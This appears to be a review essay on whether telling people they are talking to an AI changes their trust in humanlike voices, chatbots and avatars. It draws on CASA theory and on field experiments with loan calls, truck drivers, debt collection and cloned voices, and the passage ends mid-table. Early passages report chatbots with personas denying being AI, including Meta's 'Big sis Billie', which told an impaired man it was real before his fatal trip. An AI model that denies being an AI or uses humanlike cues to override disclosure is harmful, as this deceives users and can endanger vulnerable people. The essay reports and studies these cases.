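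Developers often give a model a persona, meaning a character with a name, a history and a manner of speaking. A persona can lead people to take the model for a human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans*, judges who chatted by text with both a model and a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had a persona. Without the persona, the figure fell sharply.

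An AI playing a human character may also deny being an AI. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 their scam persona, then challenged each model in five ways, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. In 300 attempts, no model admitted to being an AI. The companies had trained their models to be honest about this, but an instruction not to reveal it was enough to override the training. A product that behaved this way in the EU would not meet the Commission's demand for truthful answers, even if it opened with a perfect notice.

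In August 2025, Reuters reported on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whom a stroke had left cognitively impaired. He had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. The chat was in text, with no voice or moving face. It had a notice at the top that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The chatbot flirted with him, contradicted the notice by repeatedly telling him it was real, and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He set out to catch a train there in March 2025, fell on the way, and died of his injuries.

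We don't know whether he never read the line or read it and believed Billie instead. Either way, the notice was at a disadvantage. It appeared once, before he had any reason to doubt, and described "messages" in general. The denials came later, in the first person, in reply to him, from a character he had grown fond of. One case involving a man with a serious impairment doesn't show how often this happens. But the same imbalance would arise on a phone call, where the notice is gone once it has been spoken.

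Notices may also change how people judge calls that come without one. Mitrevska and colleagues describe research in which warning labels on some news items made the unlabelled ones seem more credible, even after the researchers had explained the labelling policy. If people get used to honest companies announcing their AI, they may start to take the lack of a notice as a sign that a human is calling. That would help scammers, who will not give the notice.

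## Why people respond socially to something they know is a machine

A person may believe a notice that they are talking to an AI while its voice still sounds warm and human. Whether they then treat it differently depends on why people respond socially to machines at all. Some psychologists hold that this response is automatic and that knowledge barely affects it. Others think it depends on a sense that someone is there, which a notice can take away. Another concern is that a notice does the most damage to the most lifelike systems, because people expected more of them.

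### Politeness to a computer

People tend to rate a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks for the rating. In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people do the same for a computer. A desktop computer gave each student 20 facts about American culture and a 12-question test, then reported that the student had got eight answers right and praised its own teaching. The student then gave 21 ratings of the session, on adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly". Some students typed their ratings into the same computer and others into an identical one in the next room.

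According to Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, students were more polite about a computer when they scored it without changing machines. They gave it an average of 5.6, while those who moved next door gave it 4.5. The researchers had tried to keep the computer from seeming human, so it had no face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer". Nass, Moon and Carney later found the same politeness in another 30 people who used computers that spoke.

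B. J. Fogg ran a similar experiment on returning favours. After a computer had helped people with one task, it prompted them to sort coloured squares by brightness, supposedly for its own use. People did more of this work for a computer that had been helpful, although they didn't report feeling they owed it anything.

Nass and his colleagues called their account "computers are social actors". Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, extended it to television and other media. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was alive, and usually a person, so people react to social behaviour from a machine as if it came from a person. They claimed that everyone reacts this way and that "thinking will not make it go away".

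In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) called the reaction mindless, meaning that people follow a social script, a routine learned from many similar encounters such as ordering a drink at a bar, and overlook the signs that it doesn't fit. The students already knew they were rating a computer, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice. On this account, a notice should change very little, however the machine sounds.

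The politeness experiment supports that conclusion less than it seems, because it compared one computer with another, not with a human. If, hypothetically, students had rated a human teacher 7.0 to their face and 4.5 behind their back, politeness to a human would be worth 2.5 points, against 1.1 for the computer. Knowing that the teacher was a machine would then have removed more than half of the politeness. People can respond socially to a known machine and still respond much less than they would to a person. The notice effect is the size of that gap, which the experiment did not measure.

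### Whether the effect has lasted

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people, following the original script closely. Both groups gave the computer an average rating of 5.7. The published figures from the original study imply a gap of roughly 1.6 standard deviations between the groups, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Heyselaar's estimate of the gap was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.3. Her experiment therefore rules out an effect close to the original size, but not a small one.

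She suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them, and that they will stop responding this way to chatbots and robots, as they have with desktop computers. Some earlier results fit this. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to the voice assistant Alexa, but not to robots in 2021. However, they also found none to a text chatbot in 2003, when chatbots were probably still new to most people.

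A more mundane explanation is that the original comparison had ten people per group, and an experiment that small is likely to exaggerate any difference it detects. Heyselaar also points out that people today may assume all computers share data. If so, her participants could have been polite at both machines.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) propose in *Building a Stronger CASA* that, after decades of dealing with machines, people have developed scripts for them and follow these as mindlessly as the scripts they use with other people. For example, people answer a recorded phone menu in single words and feel no need to say goodbye. If this is right, telling callers that they are talking to an AI could matter a good deal, because the callers would know which script to use. But someone who has never had a conversation with a machine would have no such script, and might carry on as they would with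 a human.

### Why a voice may differ from text

Heyselaar deliberately used a machine with no voice or face, so her result provides little evidence about embodied agents. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, argue that some humanlike cues are much stronger than others. They count a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, and a human or animal shape as primary cues, any one of which is enough to provoke a social response. Language alone is a secondary cue, which provokes a social response only sometimes. When a system has several primary cues, they think people may be unable to stop themselves from responding socially.

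If a human-like voice or face affects people even when they know they are dealing with a machine, then experiments with text chatbots underestimate how strongly people respond to one after being told it is an AI. There is modest evidence for this effect. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 American adults clicked a button to put preset questions to what looked like a language model. Some read the answers, and others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. The voice made the system seem more human and its answers more accurate, although the words were identical. It did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere.

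Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, showed people videos of either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot, with four voices that varied in how human they sounded. Both the body and the voice affected how human the agent seemed, but neither significantly affected trust. A meta-analysis by Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007) found that adding a face to an interface explained about 2.5% of the variation in people's responses, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The effects were larger on questionnaire answers than on behavior.

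Faces and voices have improved a lot since 2007, so the face result may well be too low for today's systems. Still, these studies suggest that an agent can seem much more human without people trusting it much more. They don't test whether a notice would make a difference, because the participants already knew what they were dealing with.

### Belief and realism as substitutes

Nass and Reeves gave almost no role to people's knowledge that they are dealing with a machine, but the psychologist Jim Blascovich and his colleagues made it central. Blascovich, Loomis and colleagues (2002) proposed a model of social influence in virtual reality, which Blascovich and Beall (2010) set out more fully in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*. In this model, a virtual figure influences people once the belief that a human controls it and the realism of its behaviour together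 pass a threshold. More of one makes up for less of the other, so a crude figure can influence people who believe a human controls it, while one they know is a program must behave with almost perfect realism.

For Blascovich and Beall, realism mostly means movement. A figure needs a body that can make human gestures, but a photographic likeness adds little beyond showing who the figure is. By this standard, the nodding and interrupting that Tavus built into its Griffin avatar should matter more than how realistic its skin looks. Blascovich and Beall wrote about visible figures, but it seems reasonable to apply their account to hesitation and timing on a phone call.

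The model is a diagram without numbers, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the effect of a notice. In this example, people's belief that they are talking to a human and the system's realism are each scored from 0 to 10, and the system sways people's deliberate decisions when the two scores add up to at least 10. A notice that people believe lowers the belief score to 1.

| | Realism | Belief without notice | Total without notice | Total with notice |
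|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text chatbot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Good phone voice | 7 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| Near-perfect video figure | 9 | 9 | 18 | 10 |

The notice lowers only the phone voice below the threshold of 10. The chatbot was already below it, and the video figure stays at it. If the model is right, notices work best on systems that people mistake for humans but stop responding to socially once they know. As voices and faces improve, systems would move out of that range, and notices would become less effective as more people came to need them.

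The threshold also depends on how much the situation matters to the person. Blascovich and Beall contrast falling in love with chatting about the weather. In small talk, a program can influence people who know it is a program even if it is not very realistic, but it has to be highly realistic to influence them in something important. If the threshold for small talk were 6 instead of 10, the phone voice would still influence people after the notice. If it were 12 for a decision about surgery, even the video figure would not influence them. A notice would then protect people most when they have most to lose, which is roughly what the European Commission wants.

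Automatic reactions, by contrast, hardly depend on belief. People flinch when a virtual figure throws a punch, and tend to nod when it nods, whether or not they think a human controls it, so a notice that it is an AI shouldn't change these reactions. It is less clear whether warmth towards a voice is also automatic. Someone may warm to a voice before thinking about it, then use that feeling when deciding whether to follow its advice.

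The text chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment changed people's opinions, although it had no movement or voice and hardly anyone took it for a human. This is hard to reconcile with Blascovich and Beall's model. They count persuasion as a kind of social influence, so a plain chatbot should have had trouble persuading anyone. A defender of the model could reply that the chatbot's arguments persuaded people as a leaflet might, without any sense of another person being there. That is plausible, but it means that the model covers only part of what makes an AI persuasive, and a notice that removed the sense of another person might leave most of the persuasion intact.

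### Changing only what people believe

The cleanest way to test whether belief matters is to show everyone the same figure and vary only what they think controls it. Von der Pütten and colleagues did this with their virtual woman. They found no clear effect of belief, but people did react differently when she behaved more realistically. These results fit the social-actors account better than the threshold model, although the experiment was small.

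The meta-analysis *Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) combined many such comparisons and found the opposite, that avatars had more social influence than agents. In this literature, an avatar is a figure that a human controls, or that people believe a human controls, and an agent is one that a computer controls. (Companies now use "avatar" for any talking face.)

Zhou and colleagues object that this analysis pooled feelings, task performance and bodily reactions as if they were the same thing. This matters because believing that a human is in control seems to affect some responses much more than others. Felnhofer, Knaust and colleagues (2023) analysed different responses separately in a meta-analysis of 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 people. When people thought a human controlled the figure, their sense of being with someone was 0.65 standard deviations stronger and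 their ratings of the figure were 0.30 higher, but their behaviour towards it did not differ. Averaging the three results would give about 0.3, which would understate the effect on the sense of being with someone and suggest an effect on behaviour that the meta-analysis did not find.

The effect of belief also depended on the task. Belief affected the sense of company more in neutral tasks than in unpleasant ones, and it affected ratings more in pleasant tasks than in neutral or mixed ones. Someone doing something stressful with a virtual figure may have little attention to spare for who controls it. If so, a notice may have less effect on an anxious caller.

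Felnhofer and colleagues interpret the lack of a difference in behaviour as support for the idea that automatic reactions do not depend on what people believe they are interacting with. But some behaviours, such as lending a figure money, are decisions, even if others, such as standing back from it, are nearly automatic. Twenty studies with an average of 46 people each are also a small basis for concluding that several different kinds of behaviour are unaffected.

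One experiment suggests that even near-automatic behaviour can depend on what people believe they are interacting with. Bailenson, Blascovich and colleagues (2003) had a figure walk up to people in virtual reality and led them to believe that either a human or a computer controlled it. When the figure invaded their personal space, people moved further away if they thought a computer controlled it. Neither theory predicts this. An intrusion may feel worse coming from a machine, or people may feel free to back away when they don't think they will offend anyone.

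The second reading fits what Zhou and colleagues found when they compared human and artificial partners that performed equally well. People were less generous and cooperative towards artificial partners (by 0.65 standard deviations) and showed less moral concern for them (by 0.38). But they took nearly the same risks in trusting them (a difference of 0.02) and adapted to them just as much, including by taking their advice. People seem to care less about a machine but rely on it as readily as on a person. Someone who learns that a caller is an AI might therefore hang up without saying goodbye, or stay on the line and do what it suggests. A notice would change how politely people treat the AI but not how much they rely on it, which is what the European Commission hopes to change.

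In those comparisons, the human and the machine often differed in appearance as well as in what people believed about them. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked whether appearance mattered. When the partners looked different, people liked the artificial one less by 0.54 standard deviations and thought it less competent by 0.61. When they looked the same, the gaps shrank to 0.06 and 0.17, and neither was significant. Those two smaller estimates rest on only 11 and 8 studies, so a moderate gap in perceived competence is still possible. But the results suggest that much of the difference in ratings comes from how machines look, and that knowing a partner is a machine may matter less once it looks human.

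When people only imagined talking to a human or a machine, they rated the machine 0.71 standard deviations worse on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs. When people actually had the conversation, the difference disappeared. A survey that asks people how they would react to an AI notice is therefore likely to exaggerate its effect in a real conversation.

What people believe about their partner may matter most in conversation. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people hold a structured text conversation with a computer, which some of them believed was a person. Those people behaved differently from the rest, although Reeves and Nass had predicted that both groups would behave alike.

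### When cues promise too much

The accounts so far predict that a humanlike voice either doesn't change the effect of a notice or weakens it. But it could also make people react worse to the notice, because a lifelike voice leads them to expect a person's understanding and the notice then disappoints them.

The roboticist Masahiro Mori described the uncanny valley in 1970. He proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human, and then they find it eerie. They would like it again only if the imitation were perfect. Syracuse University's *How Much Do We Trust Virtual Influencers?* (2025) reports similar reactions to virtual influencers, computer-generated characters with social media followings. According to Chock, whose lab studied them, an almost-human avatar can make people lose trust and feel deceived.

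The uncanny valley concerns how a thing looks and moves, so it doesn't directly predict how people will respond to a notice that they are talking to an AI. The notice could relieve people who find a face eerie because they can't tell what it is, but it would confirm the suspicions of those who already suspected a trick. Lombard and Xu add that the eeriness is itself a strong social response, since people don't find ordinary machines like toasters uncanny. The uncanny valley is therefore compatible with the idea that people react socially to machines, and shows that the reaction can be unpleasant.

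Expectancy violation theory, which researchers first developed for conversations between people, holds that people judge a partner partly by the gap between what they expected and what they got. Suppose an AI caller's lifelike voice leads someone to expect understanding they would rate 8 out of 10, and they get a 6. The theory predicts that they will be disappointed, but that the same 6 would please them if a crude voice had led them to expect a 3.

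The timing of the notice matters. A notice in the opening sentence lowers expectations before the conversation begins, so a fluent voice may be a pleasant surprise. A notice ten minutes later, or a reluctant admission when the person asks, comes after expectations have risen and may disappoint. The EU AI Act's requirement to inform people no later than the first interaction should limit this disappointment, though that is not among the Act's stated reasons.

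Some people generally believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans, a belief called the "machine heuristic". Chock's lab found that people who hold it strongly rated virtual influencers as more influential than human ones. Telling these people that they are talking to an AI might raise their trust.

In De Cicco and colleagues' experiment with a food-ordering chatbot, the notice lowered trust only when the chatbot lacked emojis and friendlier language. This is evidence against the disappointment account, at least in text, because under that account the friendlier chatbot should have raised expectations and made the notice more damaging. But the notice came in the chatbot's first line, before customers had much time to expect anything, so the experiment doesn't show what a later notice would do.

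### What each account predicts for a notice

Other theories each concern a single outcome. Under the persuasion knowledge model, for example, people resist once they recognise an attempt to sway them, and some psychologists think people confide more in machines because they fear a machine's judgement less. The table covers the broader accounts. In it, "drop" means people trust or follow the system less because of the notice, and the plain agent is one that people recognise as a machine even without the notice.

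The social-actors account and the threshold model make the same predictions for a very plain agent and for a near-perfect one. To distinguish between the two accounts, an experiment would need to include an agent that is convincing but not flawless.

| Account | Plain agent | Humanlike agent | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | Little or no drop | Little or no drop | People who believe the notice treat a lifelike voice very differently |
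| Separate scripts for machines | Little or no drop | A drop if people would otherwise have thought it human | People used to talking to AI go on treating a voice as human after a notice |
| Threshold model | Little or no drop | A drop for a good imitation, none for a near-perfect one | The drop is just as large for a near-perfect agent |
| Uncanny valley | No effect | Unclear: relief if people were puzzled, distrust if they suspected a trick | Almost-human agents seem no eerier than plain ones |
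| Expectancy violation | A small drop | A larger drop, especially after a late notice | Humanlike cues shrink the drop even when the notice comes late |

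## Phone calls in which the voice says it is a machine

Some companies have tested AI notices on their own customers during ordinary business calls, without telling them about the experiment. These field experiments show what people do when a real loan or job is on offer. Their weakness is that companies record what matters to them, such as sales, and seldom ask customers what they understood.

### A loan offer

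Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, reported an early experiment of this kind. More than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received a tightly scripted sales call. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, describe the offer as an attractive loan renewal that customers accepted or refused within a minute.

Some customers spoke to a proficient human worker, some to an inexperienced one, and the rest to a chatbot. The chatbot told customers what it was at the start, after the conversation, after the purchase, or never, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

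Without a notice, the chatbot sold as much as the proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. With a notice at the start of the call, purchase rates fell by 79.7% in relative terms. If 20 in 100 customers would have bought without the notice (an invented figure), about 4 would have bought with it. Customers who got the notice were curt and ended their calls sooner. They also thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent.

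A late notice reduced sales less than an early one. This is some evidence against the idea that a late notice disappoints people more, although expectations have little time to rise in a one-minute call. But a notice after the purchase can't help anyone decide whether to buy, and the EU rule wouldn't allow it.

Luo and colleagues varied the timing of the notice but not how human the chatbot sounded, so they couldn't test whether humanlike cues would have protected sales. They found that customers with more experience of AI reacted less to the notice. The same notice might therefore reduce sales less today.

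### Six scripts for truck drivers

The experiment with 11,000 Chinese truck drivers varied both the notice and the humanlike cues. The platform, YunYou Freight, passes each order to about ten drivers to find a suitable one. The experiment ran before the end of 2022, so its chatbot was much less fluent than today's voice agents.

Xu and colleagues assigned the drivers at random to six groups:

- a plain script with no notice (the control group);
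- the plain script with a notice;
- a script with interjections, such as "mm-hmm" and "super";
- a script with filler words, such as "that, uh";
- a script with both interjections and fillers;
- a script with interjections, fillers and a notice.

The first two groups and the last two form a two-by-two experiment. The humanlike version differs from the plain one only in these added words, so the experiment tests humanlike speech, not a more realistic voice.

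The main outcomes were response, conversation length and intention to accept the order. *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where Xu works, describes the effect on response as drivers hanging up. "Response" can't just mean picking up the phone, because drivers hear the notice only after they answer.

The main analysis measures drivers' interest, not loads delivered, and counts a driver as interested at any of three levels of intention (low, middle or high). Xu and colleagues' sample sizes for each level imply that 5,019 of the 10,703 drivers showed some interest, 2,854 of them at the low level and only 265 at the high one. Most of the "intention to accept" is therefore weak.

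The table's percentages for each group are approximate, calculated from the estimates in the appendix and the overall totals. The bottom row comes directly from those estimates and is in percentage points.

| | Responded: plain script | Responded: humanlike script | Interested: plain script | Interested: humanlike script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 85 | 93 | 37 | 50 |
| Notice | 74 | 87 | 38 | 52 |
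| Notice effect | −11.1 | −5.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

### Whether humanlike speech weakened the notice

The notice reduced response by 11.1 points with the plain script and by 5.5 points with the humanlike one, so by this measure humanlike speech halved the drop. The difference between the two effects (the interaction) is −5.5 − (−11.1) = +5.6 points. Its standard error is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

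But the notice increased the share of drivers who did not respond by about the same proportion with both scripts. That share rose from about 14.6% to 25.7% with the plain script and from about 7.4% to 12.9% with the humanlike script, an increase of about 75% in each case. In Xu and colleagues' logistic regression, the notice likewise cut the odds of a response roughly in half with either script.

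One reading is that humanlike speech kept more drivers on the line, but the notice put off the same proportion of those who might leave. The platform cares about the difference in percentage points because it wants to know how many drivers it will lose. The proportions matter at least as much for whether people disregard a notice when the speaker sounds human, and they provide no evidence that people do.

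The humanlike script with a notice did about as well on response as the plain script without one (87% against 85%, a difference that could easily be chance). Xu and colleagues are therefore right that humanlike speech can make up for the response lost to a notice. However, a notice can still lower response even when humanlike speech raises it by a similar amount.

UNC Kenan-Flagler describes the improvement from humanlike speech as similar with or without a notice. This is true of intention, which rose by 15.0 points over the control group with the notice and 13.3 without it, but response rose by 1.8 points with the notice and 7.3 without it.

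### Fewer responses but no less interest

The notice had no detectable effect on interest with either script. The interaction for interest is 1.7 − 0.8 = +0.9 points (95% interval about −4 to +5), so the experiment can't rule out a modest interaction in either direction.

The notice drove away 11 drivers in 100 but did not reduce the number who were interested in the load. The simplest explanation is that most of those who left would have turned it down anyway. In the control group, about 37 of the 85 drivers who responded were interested (43%), compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the group that heard the notice. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap of 7.5 points in their own analysis of the drivers who responded.

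That gap does not show that the notice made anyone keener, because drivers chose whether to respond after hearing the notice, so the two groups of responders are no longer comparable. Some drivers who wanted work may also have hung up while others warmed to a platform that seemed honest, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

Adding more humanlike cues did not always help. Fillers alone raised interest by 19.7 points over the control group, but fillers and interjections together raised it by only 13.3. Interjections such as "Super!" may have sounded forced in a conversation about a load of plastic pellets.

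The best voice may also vary with the kind of call. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls, in which no voice worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones persuaded better than flirtatious ones, and the apparent age of the voice made no overall difference. Results also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the size or rank of the city, and whether the call came on a weekday. The experiments did not test notices, but they are a reason not to assume that a well-placed "uh" would offset a notice in, say, a call from a bank.

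### What the drivers heard

One weakness of the experiment is the notice's vague wording, which the European Commission might well reject. Many drivers may have understood "intelligent customer service", a common Chinese name for a customer-service chatbot, but the chatbot then called itself the dispatcher, which is a human job title. We can't tell from drivers' response or interest how many of them knew by the end of the call that they were talking to a machine.

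The transcripts suggest another problem. In the control group, the chatbot greeted the driver and waited for a reply before it introduced itself. In the group that heard the notice, the chatbot's first line also included the company's name and the words "customer service". Drivers who hung up may therefore have been avoiding a machine or what sounded like a sales call. A further group that heard "I am customer service from YunYou Logistics", without the word "intelligent", would have separated these two explanations.

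These problems could skew the result in opposite directions. If many drivers missed the point of the notice, a clearer one might have caused a drop of more than 11 points. If the words "customer service" put drivers off, less of the drop was due to AI. The 11.1 points are the effect of that sentence in that place, so we can't treat them as the effect of knowing that the caller is a machine.

Some drivers probably already knew the caller was a machine. Of 1,000 drivers whom Xu and colleagues later picked at random, 572 had received calls from the chatbot both before and after the platform changed its script. Drivers who had heard it several times might well have recognised it, in which case the notice would only have reminded them.

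People called by a newer system may be less likely to know that it is a machine. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a call about property from "Daniel" to a radio host in Brisbane, who took several minutes to realise that Daniel was an AI. A notice at the start of that call might have affected her more than it would affect a driver who had spoken to the same chatbot the week before.

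### Trust and the information drivers gave

Xu and colleagues propose that humanlike speech worked by increasing trust. Their evidence is that drivers gave the humanlike chatbot more information. About half of the drivers in the control group gave some. The share was 8.6 points higher when the chatbot used interjections and fillers, and 7.5 points higher when it also gave the notice. The notice therefore went with a share about 1 point lower for the humanlike script, compared with 2.9 points lower for the plain script. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

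The gain of 8.6 points probably does not measure trust. A driver who hangs up gives no information, so a script that keeps 7 more drivers in 100 on the line would collect more information even if nobody trusted the chatbot any more than before. The gain is not much larger than those 7 points.

The chatbot also asks different questions depending on what the driver says. The driver who told it the truck's location, destination and arrival time did so after turning down a load, so drivers who refuse can reveal more than drivers who accept. Drivers also need little trust to tell a dispatcher where their truck is, because doing so has little downside and may bring in work. Stronger evidence of trust would come from asking drivers how much they trusted the chatbot, or from seeing whether they set off for a pickup based only on what it told them.

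### When the caller wants something unpleasant

Choi and colleagues studied calls from a Chinese consumer lender that used both human and AI callers to collect overdue debts. Unlike truck drivers, who gain from accepting a load, the people called had something to lose. The study did not test telling people that the caller was an AI, but an earlier version of the paper, *Better than Human?* (2024), described the AI's voice as "easily recognized as not human".

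For a random tenth of larger debts, the lender randomly assigned an AI or a human to make the calls for the first few days, after which humans made all the calls. The borrowers in this comparison were behind on a payment for the second time. Choi and colleagues found that, on the first call each borrower answered, people were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds than on a human. But conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter on average, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Those who did promise were also less likely to keep their word. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers had.

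Most of that gap closed once humans took over, but a difference of about 0.8 points remained after a month and barely shrank over the next eleven months. The effect of a first call from an inexperienced human, by contrast, faded within days. Choi and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to break a promise to a machine because they don't feel morally obliged to it.

This is almost the reverse of what happened with the truck drivers, who left when they heard the notice but were no less interested overall. The difference may be that a load is worth the same whoever offers it, while much of the pressure to repay a debt comes from the discomfort of letting a person down. If so, knowing that the caller is an AI should matter most when the caller relies on guilt, obligation or embarrassment.

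The debt experiment can't settle this, because the human callers were also better at conversation than the AI. They could deal with complicated excuses, while the AI sorted each reply into one of five categories and ended the call if none fit. Some of the 21 points may therefore reflect the AI's poor conversation rather than what borrowers believed about the caller. Researchers could repeat the test using a modern voice agent for both groups, varying only whether borrowers are told it is an AI.

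### A lost call or an informed choice

Drivers who hang up cost YunYou Freight money. UNC Kenan-Flagler points out that managers might conclude that transparency is too expensive, since even a small fall in response adds up across a large business. It recommends pairing the notice with humanlike speech to be honest and keep the calls productive.

Drivers who hang up may be making sensible use of the notice. People who don't want to talk to a machine can only act on that if they know they are talking to one, and the EU rule exists partly to make sure they know. On this view, it would be more worrying if nobody reacted to the notice than if it drove some people away. The drivers who hung up also seem to have lost little, since the platform found as many interested drivers with the notice as without it.

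It is harder to say whether the notice helped Luo and colleagues' customers. Sales fell by four-fifths. If the loan was a good one, the notice made many customers worse off by leading them to refuse it out of prejudice against machines. But if they would have accepted only because a friendly human seemed to be vouching for the loan, the notice saved them from a debt they didn't want. Sales figures would look the same in both cases. To judge whether customers' trust was better calibrated, researchers would need to know how borrowers fared afterwards, for example whether those who renewed the loan struggled to repay it.

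The same doubt applies to the offsetting effect of humanlike speech. More drivers may have stayed on the line because the call was more pleasant, which is harmless. Or the hesitations may have led some to discount the notice and assume that a person was speaking, which would defeat the notice's purpose. The notice had the same proportional effect in both versions, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely, but only asking the drivers could confirm it.

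The platform has since adopted the humanlike features. Among the 572 drivers who received calls before and after the change, response rose by 6.8 points and interest by 12.4. There was no comparison group, so a busier freight market could explain part of the rise.

Companies in the EU must now generally include a notice in such calls, but they can still compare different notices. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered plan for such a comparison with 8,000 customers of a large technology company, whose AI phones them to arrange appointments. Half would hear a standard introduction, and the other half would also hear a sentence explaining why an AI was calling, such as that it could offer an earlier appointment. The registry entry has no results yet.

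## Trust in a voice or face that is labelled as AI

A driver who hangs up on a chatbot may distrust it or may be busy. Laboratory and online experiments can examine trust more closely, and most record how people rate the speaker or whether they act, or intend to act, on what it tells them. These measures don't show whether the speaker deserved the trust, so they don't capture calibrated trust, which the European Commission hopes a notice will improve.

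To measure calibrated trust, researchers have to know which advice was right. They can then compute

calibrated trust = share of correct advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

A person scores 100 points for following all the good advice and none of the bad, and 0 for following good and bad advice equally often, regardless of how much they trust the adviser.

In the earlier example, the AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A person who accepts every answer follows 100% of both the right and the wrong ones, and scores 0. If a notice makes them reject 20 answers indiscriminately, they follow 64 of the 80 right answers (80%) and 16 of the 20 wrong ones (80%), and still score 0. If they instead reject 15 wrong answers and only 5 right ones, they follow 94% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, and score 69. Trust falls by the same amount in both cases, so researchers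 who recorded only ratings, or only how often people followed the AI, could not distinguish the two.

The score leaves out how often the system is right. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 questions right, and someone follows 60% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If they use their own judgment on the rest and are right half the time, they score 40 and get 78 answers right. Someone who accepted every answer would score 0 but get 95 answers right.

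### An investment game with a copied voice

In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, a 2022 conference paper, Schanke, Burtch and Ray had 1,118 people in the US and Canada play one round of an investment game with a partner. The player chooses to go in or stay out. If the player goes in, the partner can either take the money and leave the player with nothing, or roll a die, which gives both of them a payoff five times out of six. Going in therefore means trusting the partner to roll. In this version the partner was always a program, and it always rolled.

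Before playing, each participant phoned a number and read out a consent statement, which was recorded. Some then received a message from their partner, usually a promise to roll. The researchers had taken these messages from human players in an earlier study. The message came as text, in a standard male computer voice, or in a copy of the participant's own voice that software had just made from the phone recording. Some participants who got a spoken message or no message learned before choosing that their partner was an AI.

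The notice made no detectable difference. About 75% of participants went in, with or without it. The groups had 458 and 660 people, so the experiment could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

The voice mattered more than the notice. The paper's regression implies that about 68% of people went in when the partner sent no message, 79% after a message in the standard voice, 83% after a written message and 86% after a message in their own voice. The highest figure for any group was 89.5%, among the 115 people who heard their own voice and also got the notice, compared with about 83% for those who heard their own voice without it. The notice may have raised trust slightly, but a gap of six or seven points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

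To find out why a familiar voice helps, Schanke and colleagues ran a second experiment with 666 people, who all knew their partner was an AI. They compared the participant's own voice with the standard voice and a randomly chosen stranger's voice, and measured how far each differed from the participant's in pitch and three aspects of voice quality. The closer the AI's voice was to the participant's, the more likely the participant was to choose to trust it. The researchers attribute this to a general liking for people who resemble us. If they are right, people feel this liking even when they know they are talking to an AI, as the social-actors account would predict.

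Schanke, Burtch and Ray later published the work in a journal as *Digital Lyrebirds*, again reporting that people trusted an agent more when it spoke in a copy of their own voice. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new articles, this effect did not depend on whether people knew their partner was a bot. If so, a notice would not protect people from it. Schanke and colleagues note that a company could copy a customer's voice on the spot from a short clip of them speaking, without storing anything.

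There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The copied voices were rough because the software had only a phone recording of each voice, and Schanke and colleagues suspect that many participants recognised a machine without being told. If so, the notice would have added little, which may be why it had no effect here but cut sales by four-fifths in Luo and colleagues' loan calls. The own-voice message also did no better than plain text. After correction for multiple comparisons, the advantage of the labelled copy over the standard voice was only suggestive (p < 0.1).

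The game also can't measure calibrated trust, because the partner never cheated. Going in was always a reasonable choice, so a voice that persuaded more people to go in did them no harm. If the partner had always taken the money, the same voice would have caused more people to lose money.

### A generated presenter in a dentist's video

The best test of labelling a face as AI uses a recorded video. In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) asked 650 American adults in December 2023 to imagine getting a dental implant and receiving an aftercare video from their dentist. Every video had the same script, presented by a real woman, a photorealistic avatar or a cartoon-like avatar. Some of the people who saw an avatar were also told that AI had generated the video. Participants then rated, from 1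 to 7, how likely they were to follow the instructions and to return to the same dentist.

People who saw the real woman gave average ratings of 6.52 for following the instructions and 6.48 for returning. The avatars' averages below are calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| | Follow instructions: photorealistic | Follow instructions: cartoon | Return to dentist: photorealistic | Return to dentist: cartoon |
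|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 6.53 | 6.27 | 6.32 | 5.97 |
| Notice | 6.36 | 6.42 | 6.16 | 6.16 |
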